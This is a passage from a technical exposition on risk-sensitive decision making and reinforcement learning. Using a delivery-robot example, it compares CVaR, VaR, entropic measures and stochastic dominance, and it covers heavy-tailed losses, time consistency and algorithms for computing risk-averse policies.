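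In *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022), the forecaster Nuño Sempere calls it absurd to leave the comparison undefined whenever neither option dominates. He treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail, for example because they are infinite. This seems the better use of dominance. Tarsney's rule does give an answer when neither option dominates, which is that both are permissible, but that doesn't help an operator who has to pick one.

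Another worry is that what someone must do here should not depend on facts about distant parts of the world that the choice doesn't affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes *separability* principles, under which a prospect that is better for some group and equally good for everyone else is better overall. First-order dominance is consistent with this idea in one direction, since adding independent noise never destroys dominance. But noise can create dominance where there was none, so uncertainty about people whom the choice doesn't affect can make an option compulsory. Tarsney concedes that this looks implausible at first, but defends it. His later paper on decisions under background uncertainty, *Expected Value, to a Point*, has been accepted by *Noûs*.

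Even those who accept the theory for charitable giving should hesitate to apply it to a delivery robot. With the background that made D dominate A, the operator loses 200 points or more, relative to the background's centre, in 12% of episodes, for reasons unrelated to the robot. Few delivery firms face losses like that. Much of what varies, such as the weather, also affects how often the robot fails, so it is not independent of the policy's return. The conditions also require that an injury and an unrelated gain elsewhere can be added together, which the injured pedestrian has no reason to accept.

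## What the criteria say about rare catastrophes

So far, robot D has had a one in a thousand chance of a collision, which scores −200. To see how each criterion handles rare disasters in general, suppose D scores −L with probability p and 10 otherwise, while the other robots stay the same. When p is smaller than the risk level α, D's values under the criteria are as follows.

- **Mean:** 10 − p(L + 10)
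- **VaR:** 10
- **CVaR:** 10 − p(L + 10)/α
- **Entropic:** −(1/β) log[(1 − p)e^(−10β) + p·e^(βL)]

When α is larger than p, a large loss L therefore lowers the mean by about pL and CVaR by about pL/α, but doesn't affect VaR. When α is no larger than p, both VaR and CVaR equal −L. The table gives the loss at which robot A, which fails to deliver in 5% of episodes but never hits anyone, scores the same as D.

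| Criterion | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, 5% | never | never |
| Mean | 490 | 499,990 |
| CVaR, 5% | 490 | 499,990 |
| CVaR, 1% | 90 | 99,990 |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | about 173 | about 847 |
| SSD (A dominates D) | 490 | 499,990 |

Under the mean and CVaR, a disaster that is a thousand times rarer has to be about a thousand times worse to have the same effect. Under the entropic measure, it has to be only about 670 points worse, because the loss enters exponentially. For the same reason, Sadana and colleagues warn that a few disasters missing from the data can badly distort an entropic score.

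CVaR at 5% gives the same threshold as the mean because neither robot earns more than 10, and neither earns less than 10 in more than 5% of episodes. All the shortfalls of both robots lie inside the tail, so CVaR ranks the robots by their average shortfall, as the mean does. Good outcomes inside the tail can also offset a worse disaster. Suppose a change to D raises the return on an on-time delivery from 10 to 15 and the damage in a collision from 200 to 400. CVaR at 5% rises from 5.8 to 6.7 because on-time deliveries make up 98% of the tail.

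For second-order stochastic dominance (SSD), it is enough to compare average shortfalls at targets of 0 and 10. When p is one in a thousand, A's shortfalls are 0 and 0.5, and D's are 0.001L and 0.001(L + 10). A's shortfall is no larger than D's at either target, and so A dominates D, exactly when L is at least 490. For smaller losses, SSD doesn't rank the two. This includes the original loss of 200, where D is better than A on both the mean and CVaR at 5%.

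SSD never ranks D above A, however small p is, because D has the worse worst outcome. But it doesn't rank A above D either until the disaster is bad enough to bring D's average down to A's. If the disaster happens once in a million episodes, the loss must be about half a million points. FSD never ranks A above D, however large the loss, because D is always more likely to return 10. Dominance therefore can't be relied on to rule out policies with rare catastrophes, though it never ranks such a policy above one with a better worst outcome.

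### If the designer misjudged the disaster

The score of a collision is a guess, so it matters whether a ranking would survive a better guess. As noted earlier, an FSD verdict survives if the true value is an increasing function h of the recorded return, because u(h(z)) is then one of the utility functions that FSD already covers. An SSD verdict survives if h is also concave. To see why, take any increasing concave utility function u, any returns a and b, and any weight w between 0 and 1. Then

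u(h(wa + (1−w)b)) ≥ u(w·h(a) + (1−w)·h(b)) ≥ w·u(h(a)) + (1−w)·u(h(b)).

The first step holds because h is concave and u is increasing, and the second holds because u is concave. So u(h(z)) is also concave, and SSD already covers it.

If a designer understated all disasters by the same factor, a function of this kind can correct the scores by multiplying negative returns by some k greater than 1 and leaving the rest unchanged. B and C still dominate A after any such correction. CVaR ranks D above A at first, but the ranking reverses once k exceeds 2.45, because the collision then scores below −490. SSD did not rank A and D before the correction. Afterwards A could dominate D, but D cannot dominate A, because D's worst outcome is still worse than A's.

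Some corrections are not concave. Suppose one policy always causes 100 points of damage, and another causes either 200 points or none with equal probability. The first dominates the second at second order. If the designer then learns that the smaller accident actually causes 190 points of damage, while the larger one still causes 200, the first policy has a much lower mean return and no longer dominates. An SSD ranking holds when the understatement grows with the severity of the harm, but it may fail when the designer underrated only moderate harms. It may also fail if disasters turn out to be milder than recorded, as when A dominates D at a loss of 500 but not at 300.

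FSD avoids these problems because, as Tarsney notes, it depends only on the order of the outcomes. The designer has to know that a collision is worse than a late parcel, but not whether it is 20 or 30 times as bad. This robustness isn't enough reason to trust a criterion, though. Any increasing rescaling of the outcomes also leaves VaR rankings unchanged, yet VaR at 5% gives D the top score of 10 however terrible its collisions are.

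### Losses with an infinite mean

So far every collision has caused the same damage, but real accidents vary, and a few account for most of the damage. A standard model is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the probability that the damage exceeds x is x^(−a) for any x of at least 1. The smaller the *tail index* a, the more common extreme damage is. If a is 1 or less, the average damage is infinite.

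Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates of the tail index from many fields. The estimates are between 0.6 and 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Casualties in pandemics and major earthquakes also have indices below 1.

Suppose the damage in D's collisions has a tail index of 0.65. Half of all collisions then do less than 3 points of damage, yet D's mean and its CVaR at every level are minus infinity. Its average shortfall is infinite at every target, so A dominates D at second order. Unlike before, the probability of a collision doesn't affect the result, which would hold even if D had one collision in a billion episodes.

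Although no real loss is infinite, Chen and Wang argue that models with infinite means often fit the data better, and that imposing a maximum can give varying or misleading results. The delivery example shows how the result can vary. If a collision can lose at most a million points, the average loss per collision is about 358 points, D has a mean of 9.63, and SSD doesn't rank A and D. If the maximum is a billion, the average loss is about 4,034, D's mean is 5.96, and A dominates D. A starts to dominate at a maximum of about 2.4 million, and hardly anyone will have seen enough accidents to know whether the true maximum is above or below that.

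Comparing two policies is harder still when both have infinite-mean losses. If one has such a collision in every thousand episodes and the other in every million, both have a mean and CVaR of minus infinity. Every risk-averse person who cares about return at all also has an expected utility of minus infinity under both policies, so SSD can't tell them apart. FSD and VaR still work, and FSD correctly ranks the policy with fewer collisions higher.

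Chen and Wang suggest repairing expected utility for cases where both policies' totals are infinite by subtracting the utilities quantile by quantile and adding up the differences. If one policy dominates at first order, its utility is at least as high as the other's at every quantile, so the repaired comparison agrees with FSD.

Infinite means also upset the usual advice to share risks. Suppose two firms each run a robot with a small probability p of an accident, and agree to split every loss equally. Each firm now pays for twice as many accidents but only half of each. To cost a firm more than x, an accident must do more than 2x of damage. Ignoring the tiny chance of two accidents at once, the probability of this is

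2p(2x)^(−a) = 2^(1−a) · p·x^(−a).

When a is 0.65, sharing makes each firm about 27% more likely to lose more than x, for every x of at least 1. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove that splitting independent Pareto losses with infinite means is worse than not splitting them, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, including when rare events trigger the losses. Anyone who prefers smaller losses and can compare the two arrangements should therefore refuse to share.

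With finite means this cannot happen unless the losses are identical, because splitting leaves each firm's average loss unchanged. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) explains the reversal: when the average loss is infinite, it is good to stay far from the average. The problem remains when losses have a maximum. In the example, sharing still makes every loss up to half the maximum more likely, and *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to Pareto losses with an upper bound.

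### When no policy is perfectly safe

The worst-outcome condition separates D from A because A never hits anyone. In practice, every robot on a public road has some chance of a collision, and a simulator may give all crashes the same score. If it does, all policies have the same worst outcome w. For a target t just above w, the average shortfall of a policy is (t − w) times its probability of w. So X can dominate Y only if X is no more likely than Y to produce w.

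If A and B each have one collision in a million episodes, in place of one failed delivery, B still dominates A. If B has two collisions and A has one, B doesn't dominate A at either order, although it delivers 20,000 more parcels on time over the million episodes.

No language model is perfectly safe either, since a model that samples its words at random can in principle produce almost any text. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, want a trained model to assign less probability to high-cost outputs than a reference model does. That comparison is still informative when both models could produce the same worst text.

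A rule that forbids any increase in the probability of the worst outcome can prevent an operator from ever acting. A robot that stays parked returns 0 every time. If B has even one chance in a trillion of hitting someone, it doesn't dominate staying parked, so an operator who starts with parked robots and switches only to a dominating policy will never deliver anything. The same rule would forbid sending out ambulances, because they might hit someone too.

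The switching rule causes the paralysis. Tarsney's rule avoids it, but only by permitting the operator either to park the robots or to send them out. Thick-tailed background risk can sometimes make one option dominate the other, but *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) notes that when we know only that the bad tail is thick, a higher mean no longer guarantees dominance.

Another option is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. This has the same weakness as VaR, because it ignores any outcome below the threshold, however bad. The result also depends on how finely the hazards are divided. A one-in-a-thousand risk of collision could consist of 10,000 hazards of one in ten million each, all below the threshold. It seems better to accept a small increase in risk openly, with a stated limit on the total, than to treat it as zero.

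### One episode or many

Even a tiny risk per episode adds up. Over 1,000 independent episodes, robot D has a 63% chance of at least one collision. Whether the operator evaluates a single episode or the total return of a batch matters a great deal. With the collision back at −200, the next table gives the CVaR at 5% for the total return divided by the number of episodes.

| Episodes in the total | A | B | C | D |
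|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 9.5 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.35 | 9.58 | 9.5 | 9.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.50 | 9.70 | 9.5 | 9.78 |

For the same robots and risk level, the best robot is C for one episode, B for a thousand and D for a million. In a single episode, a failed delivery badly lowers B's score, while most of D's tail consists of on-time deliveries. Over 1,000 episodes, B's failures largely average out, but the worst 5% of D's batches contain about 3.5 collisions on average. Over a million episodes, D's collisions average out too, and the ranking approaches the ranking by mean.

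Dominance verdicts don't change in this way. Pomatto and colleagues note that adding independent noise preserves both orders. For any one episode, the rest of the batch is such noise, so each time we replace A with B in an episode, the new total dominates the previous one.

Repetition can also create dominance. *Stochastic domination for iterated convolutions and catalytic majorization* (Aubrun and Nechita, 2007) shows this with two gambles. The first pays 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. The second pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. Neither dominates the other at first order. But the total from two rounds of the second gamble dominates the total from two rounds of the first, because both totals have a 36% chance of being at least 4, and the second is more likely to be at least 2 and at least 6. For odd numbers of rounds, dominance appears only from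 nine onwards.

But D never dominates A, however many times the episode is repeated. The worst possible total over n episodes is n times the worst possible return from one, so D's worst total is always lower than A's.

The two gambles also show that choosing one episode at a time can lead to a worse total. An operator who ranks by VaR at 50% would pick the first gamble, which scores 2, over the second, which scores 1. But choosing the first gamble twice gives a total that is first-order dominated by the total from choosing the second twice. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) show in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that, under mild conditions, separate choices between independent gambles never add up to a dominated total only if everyone ranks by the same score and that score is a weighted average of entropic measures. These measures include the mean and the worst outcome as limiting cases,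 as well as risk-seeking versions with negative β.

CVaR at 5% is not in this family, so separate choices made with it can also combine into a dominated total. The theorem applies to two departments of one firm as well as to two episodes. If the departments use different values of β, their choices can also combine into a dominated total.

Entropic scores add up over independent episodes, so the batch size never changes the ranking. With β = 0.01, D's score is 9.29 for one episode and 1,000 times that for 1,000 episodes. This is an advantage over CVaR, but the operator still has to choose β. An operator who prefers CVaR should choose the batch size to match whoever bears the loss. A year of deliveries may suit a large insurer, but not a pedestrian who is hit, because the pedestrian doesn't share in the good returns of other episodes.

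### Copies that fail together

All these totals assume independent episodes, but 1,000 copies of the same policy share the same software faults. In the extreme case, all the copies collide in the same round of deliveries with probability 0.001, and otherwise none does. The expected number of collisions per round is 1, the same as for independent copies.

| Fleet of 1,000 copies of D | Independent | Shared fault |
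|---|---|---|
| Chance of any collision | 63% | 0.1% |
| Worst possible number that has at least a 0.1% chance of occurring | 5 | 1,000 |
| Mean total return | 9,790 | 9,790 |
| VaR of the total, 5% | 9,370 | 10,000 |
| CVaR of the total, 5% | 9,272 | 5,800 |

VaR ranks the fleet with the shared fault higher, although that fleet can injure a thousand people at once. CVaR ranks the independent fleet higher, and so does every risk-averse evaluator of the total return. The CVaR of the independent fleet is at least the sum of its robots' separate CVaRs, because CVaR is superadditive, while the CVaR of the fleet with the shared fault equals that sum. This holds at every level α, so the independent fleet dominates the other at second order.

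A firm might still prefer the shared fault if the first collision would end its whole programme. Further collisions in the same round would then add little to its loss, so a 0.1% chance of any collision would be much better than a 63% chance. This firm's utility isn't a concave function of the total return, and the people who might be hit have no reason to adopt that utility function.

The operator can't tell which fleet it has by testing the robots one at a time, because each robot has the same return distribution in both fleets. It could measure D's collision rate perfectly, compute every score in this section from it, and still not know whether the fleet's worst day would involve five accidents or a thousand.

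## Risk over a sequence of decisions

So far we have treated a policy as a single choice made before the episode begins. In practice the agent chooses again at every step, after seeing part of the outcome. A plan with the best CVaR at the start can look worse than an alternative halfway through, even if the plan allowed for everything that has happened.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, describe an agent that can either take a sure loss of 4 or follow a risky route. The route returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a state B, where the agent must choose again. Turning right at B returns 0, while turning left returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

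| Plan for B | Returns over the whole episode | CVaR at 10%, from the start | CVaR at 10%, from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 (90%), 1 (9%), −2 (1%) | 0.7 | −2 |
| Right | 2 (90%), 0 (10%) | 0 | 0 |

From the start, the worst 10% of episodes are exactly those that pass through B, so CVaR at 10% averages over everything that can happen there, and turning left has the higher average. If the agent applies CVaR at 10% again once it reaches B, it considers only the worst tenth of what can follow. For turning left, that is the loss of 2, so the agent abandons its plan and turns right. The policy it follows has a CVaR of 0 from the start instead of 0.7. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) attributes the problem to the outcomes in the tail changing from one stage to the next.

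A policy is *time-consistent* if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened by then. Under the usual definition for risk measures, given in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015), a prospect that is less risky than another in every state at the next step should also be less risky now. CVaR at a fixed level does not meet this definition. Once the agent knows whether it has reached B, the plan to turn right scores at least as well as the plan to turn left in either case, yet the plan to turn left scores better at the start.

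### Static and nested risk measures

A *static* risk measure scores the return of the whole episode once, from the start. A *nested* risk measure ρ scores the last step first and works backwards, applying ρ at every step to the score of what follows:

ρ(R₁ + ρ(R₂ + ρ(R₃ + …))).

Each inner ρ uses the information the agent has by that step. Nested CVaR at 10% gives turning left at B a score of −2, so the agent plans from the start to turn right and has no reason to change course later. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that nested measures can also be calculated step by step, much like expected return, but are typically hard to interpret.

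One reason is that nested CVaR compounds caution at each step. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that either turn at B has a 10% chance of leading to a state D. From D, the agent has a 10% chance of reaching a state E, and from E a 10% chance of losing 5. In all other cases D and E return 0. Nested CVaR at 10% scores E at −5, so it also scores D, B and the whole route at −5. The agent therefore prefers the sure loss of 4, even though the loss of 5 occurs in only one episode out of 10,000 and the static CVaR of taking the route and turning right is −0.005. In general, after n nested steps at level α, the score can depend entirely on an outcome with probability αⁿ.

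However, nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR, so it does not give a lower bound on static CVaR. Suppose half of all episodes lose 8 for certain, and the other half lose 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The agent learns after one step which half it is in. At the 50% level, static CVaR is −8.2 because the worst half of outcomes includes the losses of 10. Nested CVaR is −8 because the inner step averages those losses with zeros, which gives −2, and the outer step then selects only the episodes that lose 8.

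Marthe and colleagues point out that nested objectives are not law-invariant. The score depends on both the return distribution and when the agent learns the outcome, so a nested measure can contradict even first-order dominance. Suppose policy P returns −5 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, and the outcome is decided in a single step. Policy Q returns −4 with probability 1% and 1 otherwise, but its bad outcome requires two unlucky steps, each with probability 10%. Q returns one point more than P at every quantile, yet nested CVaR at 10% is −4 for Q and −0.5 for P.

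Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, recall that the mean and the worst outcome are the only coherent, law-invariant measures that can be both static and nested, because only they decompose into steps that are themselves coherent and law-invariant. CVaR at any level between these two extremes does not decompose this way.

They also show that time consistency alone guarantees little, since it depends on how one scores the later stages. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, they construct step-by-step measures under which that policy is time-consistent. Roughly, the construction compares the policy with each alternative only on outcomes where the policy does at least as well. Because these measures depend on the policy they are meant to judge, time consistency under them is no reason to choose that policy.

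### Should the agent keep to the plan?

Gagne and Dayan compare three kinds of agent on a small grid, all using CVaR at 18%. Leaving on the right gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left gives −2, and falling off the bottom into lava gives −15. The agent can slip downwards on any move, and does so twice as often when moving right as when moving in other directions.

- The agent that commits to the static CVaR of its starting square heads right from every square, even along the edge of the lava.
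- The agent that applies CVaR afresh at each square heads right at first but turns back if it slips.
- The agent with nested CVaR quits from the start.

The committed agent would also quit if it started in the bottom row. When it reaches that row during an episode, it continues only because such episodes already belong to the worst 18% from the starting square, and CVaR depends only on the average within that tail. Turning back would lower the CVaR of the whole episode.

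This behaviour is correct for an operator who wants the highest static CVaR, but it is odd for a safety measure to lead the robot to take more chances after bad luck, when an accident is closest. Better algorithms for static CVaR will not remove the behaviour, because it follows from the measure. An operator who objects to it needs a measure that remains risk-averse inside the tail, or a separate limit on danger in each state.

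### Adding the reward so far to the state

If the operator does want static CVaR, the agent needs some memory. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that the best policy for a static measure generally depends on more than the current state. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott (2011) showed that it is enough to add the reward collected so far. Their method uses the optimization form of CVaR, which is the highest value, over all targets t, of t minus 1/α times the average shortfall below t. For a fixed target, the best policy is therefore the one with the smallest average shortfall. Let w be the number of points the agent still needs to reach the target. Without discounting, the smallest achievable average shortfall V satisfies

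V(s, w) = min over actions of E[V(s′, w − R)],

where s′ is the next state and R the reward for the step. When the episode ends, V is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. An ordinary backward calculation solves this equation, and an outer search then finds the best t.

In the example with state B, the best target at the 10% level is 1. At B the agent still needs one point. Turning right misses the target by 1 for certain, while turning left misses it by 3 with probability 0.1, or 0.3 on average. The agent therefore turns left, as planned, and the CVaR is 1 − 0.03/0.1 = 0.7. The agent now follows its plan because it judges every decision by the same risk-averse criterion, the expected shortfall from a target of one point.

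The disadvantage is that this method takes a lot of computation. The reward so far can take a huge number of values, and a computer has to solve the equation for all of them or for a grid that approximates them. Each α also needs its own search for t. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes how later work kept the extra variable but computed whole return distributions instead of average shortfalls.

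### Adding a running risk level

Yinlam Chow and co-authors (2015) proposed adding a risk level, rather than the reward, to the state. A risk level lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid works for every problem. They also hoped that a single calculation would give the best policy for every α.

Their starting point was the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary changes the probabilities. If p(s′) is the probability of each next state, and the reward for the step is counted in Z, then

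CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z | s′),

where each ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/α and the changed probabilities p(s′)ξ(s′) add up to 1. The new level αξ(s′) is the fraction of the episodes through s′ that belong to the overall worst α. In the example, all episodes through B belong to the worst 10%, so the running level rises from 10% to 100% at B. The agent then compares averages there and turns left.

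The formula is correct for a fixed policy. To find the best policy, Chow and co-authors chose the best action separately for each state and running level. Several later algorithms used the same step, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can fail no matter how fine the grid is.

In the counterexample, α is 50% and an episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 returns 10. In state 1, the agent can take a safe action that returns 0 or a risky one that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The adversary chooses how much probability to put on state 1, and in this example the running level there equals that probability. The table gives the resulting average return.

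| Adversary's probability of state 1 | Always safe | Always risky | Best action at each running level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A policy's CVaR is the lowest value in its column, which is 0 for the safe policy and −14 for the risky one. No policy that mixes the two actions has a CVaR above 0. The method of Chow and co-authors uses the last column, where the lowest value is 4. That column assumes the agent chooses the safe action when the adversary puts little probability on state 1 and the risky action when the adversary puts a lot there. No real agent can do this, because the adversary is only a device for calculating CVaR and the agent never sees its choice.

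The error comes from swapping a maximum and a minimum. Choosing a policy before the adversary responds never gives a higher value than letting the adversary go first, and here it gives a lower one. Hau and colleagues prove that the VaR decomposition avoids this error because it takes a maximum over running levels, and the order of two maxima does not matter. The decomposition that other researchers had proposed for EVaR, unlike the one for CVaR, is wrong even for a fixed policy. Methods that add the reward so far to the state are not affected.

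### Why one running level is not enough

A second example from Hau and colleagues shows that the method can choose the wrong policy as well as compute the wrong value. Godbout and Durand use this example to explain why. The episode again passes through state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and state 2 returns 200. State 1 has three actions, which we call safe, moderate and bold. The safe action returns 0, the moderate action returns 400 or −100 with equal probability, and the bold action returns 600 with probability 0.75 and −600 with probability 0.25. The table gives the CVaR of the whole episode.

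| Action in state 1 | α = 25% | α = 50% | α = 75% | α = 100% (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 67 | 100 |
| Moderate | −100 | 50 | 100 | 175 |
| Bold | −200 | 0 | 133 | 250 |

The safe action has the highest CVaR for α below 0.375, the moderate one from there to 0.6875, and the bold one above that. Each policy is strictly best at some level, so none dominates another at second order. An operator has to choose a risk level, or some other criterion, to decide among them.

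At the 50% level, the method of Chow and co-authors chooses the safe or the bold action and gives its CVaR as 100. The true CVaR is 0 for both of these actions and 50 for the moderate one. Hau and colleagues show that raising the stakes of the bold action can make the loss from such mistakes arbitrarily large.

Godbout and Durand trace the error to inconsistent running levels. The chosen policy selects the safe action in state 1 at running levels up to 50% and the bold action above that. Starting from 50%, the calculation leaves the level in state 1 at 50%, so the agent takes the safe action. But then every episode through state 1 returns 0 and belongs to the worst half, so the level should have been 100%, where the policy selects the bold action. No running level in state 1 is consistent with both the policy and the tail of returns it produces.

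They prove that the calculated value of a policy is correct exactly when some consistent set of levels exists, and that otherwise it is too high. The error therefore always makes a policy look safer than it is, which is a concern when the method is used for safety. The calculation is correct for policies that ignore the running level and for some that use it. For example, a policy that chooses the moderate action at levels of 50% or more and the safe action at lower levels gets its true value of 50.

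Godbout and Durand prove that, in this example, no single rule based on state and running level is optimal from every starting level, so a better algorithm could not find one. This does not follow simply from the fact that three different policies are best at different values of α, because a single rule could choose different actions at different running levels. Under the best policy for a starting level of 25%, half of the episodes through state 1 belong to the overall tail, so the running level there is 50%. It is also 50% under the best policies for starting levels of 50% and 75%. The agent therefore arrives in state 1 with the same running level each time, but needs to play safe in the first case, moderately in the second and boldly in the third. Godbout and Durand recommend looking for a separate policy for each starting level, which gives up one of the main advantages of the approach.

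### Replacing part of a policy

Stochastic dominance doesn't have this problem. If we replace a policy's behavior after some point with behavior that dominates it, the new policy dominates the old one over the whole episode.

To prove this, take a history h, meaning everything that has happened up to step k, and suppose the policy reaches it with probability p. Let c be the discounted reward collected by then, X the return from there on, and X′ the return after the replacement. The total return after h changes from c + γᵏX to c + γᵏX′. Episodes that do not pass through h stay the same, so for any utility function u the change in expected utility is

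E[u(Z′)] − E[u(Z)] = p · { E[u(c + γᵏX′)] − E[u(c + γᵏX)] }.

The function v(x) = u(c + γᵏx) is nondecreasing if u is, and concave if u is, so it belongs to the same class of utility functions as u. Since X′ dominates X, the bracket is never negative, so Z′ dominates Z. The proof works for both orders.

If one way of continuing from a state dominates another, the agent should prefer it whatever the reward so far, c, and does not need to remember c to make that choice. In Gagne and Dayan's example, turning left has a higher average than turning right but a lower worst outcome. Neither dominates, so dominance gives the agent no reason to abandon the plan at B.

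It follows that, if the agent may choose differently after different histories, an undominated policy never continues in a dominated way after any history it can reach. However, a policy can be dominated even if each of its choices is undominated. Suppose an episode reaches state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 1 the agent can take a sure return of 4 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10. In state 2 it can take a sure 4 or a gamble with equal chances of 1 and 11. Neither option dominates the other in either state. Gambling only in state 1 gives 0, 4, 4 or 10 with equal probability, while gambling only in state 2 gives 1, 4, 4 or 11, so the second policy dominates the first at first order.

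An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the end of the episode and safely discard dominated continuations at each state, but it must keep all the undominated ones and compare their combinations. If a state leads to ten others with three undominated continuations each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

### Why the entropic measure needs no memory

The entropic measure gives a single best continuation in each state, apart from ties, and it does so without the inconsistency of CVaR. Its exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product. If a step earns R and the rest of the episode returns Z′, then

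e^(−β(R + Z′)) = e^(−βR) · e^(−βZ′).

The rewards an agent has already collected multiply every option's expected value by the same positive factor, so they cannot change which option is best. This is the exception to the earlier point that past rewards can affect whether a gamble is worth taking.

Averaging first over what follows each next state s′, and then over the next states, gives

Ent_β(R + Z′) = Ent_β(R + Ent_β(Z′ | s′)).

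The static and nested versions of the measure are therefore the same. The highest achievable score V(s), without discounting, satisfies

V(s) = max over actions of −(1/β) log E[e^(−β(R + V(s′)))].

This is a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow. As β approaches zero, it becomes the usual equation for expected return. The entropic measure can satisfy such an equation without contradicting the result that Shapiro and Li recall, because the measure is not coherent. With a discount factor, γZ′ has the score γ·Ent_{βγ}(Z′), so the agent must use a smaller β at each later step.

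In Gagne and Dayan's example, an agent with β below about 0.93 turns left at B, and one with a higher β turns right. Each agent makes the same choice whether it plans from the start or decides on arrival.

### Computing the optimal policies for every β

Choosing β is still difficult. Marthe and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the optimal policies for a range of β values and then choosing among them with a measure that is easier to interpret, such as CVaR or the chance of falling below a threshold. They call the set of optimal policies the *optimality front*.

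The front is finite because a finite problem has finitely many policies that depend only on the state and the time step. As β changes, the same policy stays optimal until β reaches a *breakpoint*, where another becomes optimal. In randomly generated problems, the policies on either side of a breakpoint almost always differ in just one state at one time step.

DOLFIN, an algorithm by Marthe and colleagues, works backwards from the last step and stores the return distributions of the policies that are optimal so far. At each state, it measures how much better the best action is than the others at the current risk parameter β. Marthe and colleagues prove that a larger gap guarantees a wider interval of β in which the best action cannot change, so the algorithm can jump to the end of that interval. The jumps become tiny near a value of β where the best action changes, so the algorithm switches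 to small fixed steps there. In one test, it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a uniform grid of the same accuracy.

In Godbout and Durand's example, the front contains all three policies. The bold action is optimal for β up to about 0.0012, the moderate one from there to about 0.0066, and the safe one above that. An operator who wants the policy with the best CVaR at 50% can compute it for all three and choose the moderate one, which the running-level method misses.

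Marthe and colleagues' inventory problem is a better test than an example with three policies, which are easy to list by hand. A shop with room for ten units decides how many to order in each of ten periods. Demand is random, and the shop pays for ordering and storage. The front contains 20 policies. The table gives the chance, per million episodes, that the return is at most a given fraction of the best achievable mean.

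| Method | A quarter of the best mean | A third | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the front | 12.6 | 84 | 3,260 |
| Policy with the best mean | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |
| Nested threshold measure | 1,540 | 8,370 | 1,000,000 |
| Best policy with memory | 0.629 | 8.22 | 785 |

At a quarter of the best mean, the front reduces the chance of a bad result about ninefold, from 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.26 × 10⁻⁵. A policy that also depends on past rewards reduces it another twentyfold, to 6.29 × 10⁻⁷. This helps because the shop can order differently when it is close to the threshold. Marthe and colleagues note that the gap can be negligible in problems where rewards are rare, such as reaching a goal without falling off a cliff.

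The gains in CVaR are smaller. At the 5% level, the best policy on the front scores 32.54, compared with 31.45 for the policy with the best mean and 30.00 for the policy that optimizes nested CVaR. So in this problem, optimizing nested CVaR gives a lower static CVaR than ignoring risk. This is only one environment, and DOLFIN needs to know its transition probabilities, but the result is a reason not to use a nested measure just because it is easy to compute.

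The front can leave out policies that some risk-averse people would prefer. Every policy that is the only optimal one for some β is undominated at second order, because the entropic measure is consistent with that order. But exponential utilities are only a small part of the class that second-order dominance covers, so one policy can have a higher entropic score than another at every β without dominating it at second order. The earlier policies G, which usually returns 10 but sometimes 0, and H, which usually returns 8 but sometimes 18, are an example. H dominates G at third order, and exponential utility belongs to the third-order class, so H has the higher entropic score at every β. Yet the person who needs exactly 10 points prefers G. If these were the only two policies, the front would contain only H, although second-order dominance does not rule out G.

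## Training policies on a risk measure or a dominance relation

DOLFIN and similar planning algorithms need every transition probability, which designers rarely know. A learning algorithm works only from sampled episodes. It can estimate return distributions from them and choose actions based on those estimates, or it can adjust the policy directly to increase some score of the distribution.

### Learning the return distribution

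*Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole distribution of returns for each state and action, where ordinary methods estimate only the mean. Marc Bellemare and co-authors started the current line of work in 2017 with a Bellman equation for distributions. If Z(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(s′, a′),

where R is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there.

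Since a computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, a common method stores N estimated quantiles of the return for each state and action, at evenly spaced levels, and learns them by *quantile regression*. To learn the 10% quantile, for example, the algorithm compares its current estimate with each new sample of the return. If the sample is higher, the estimate rises by 0.1 of a small step, and if the sample is lower, the estimate falls by 0.9 of that step. The rises and falls cancel out on average when 10% of samples are lower than the estimate. The algorithm can learn before an episode ends, because the reward for one step plus a discounted quantile stored for the next state can serve as a sample.

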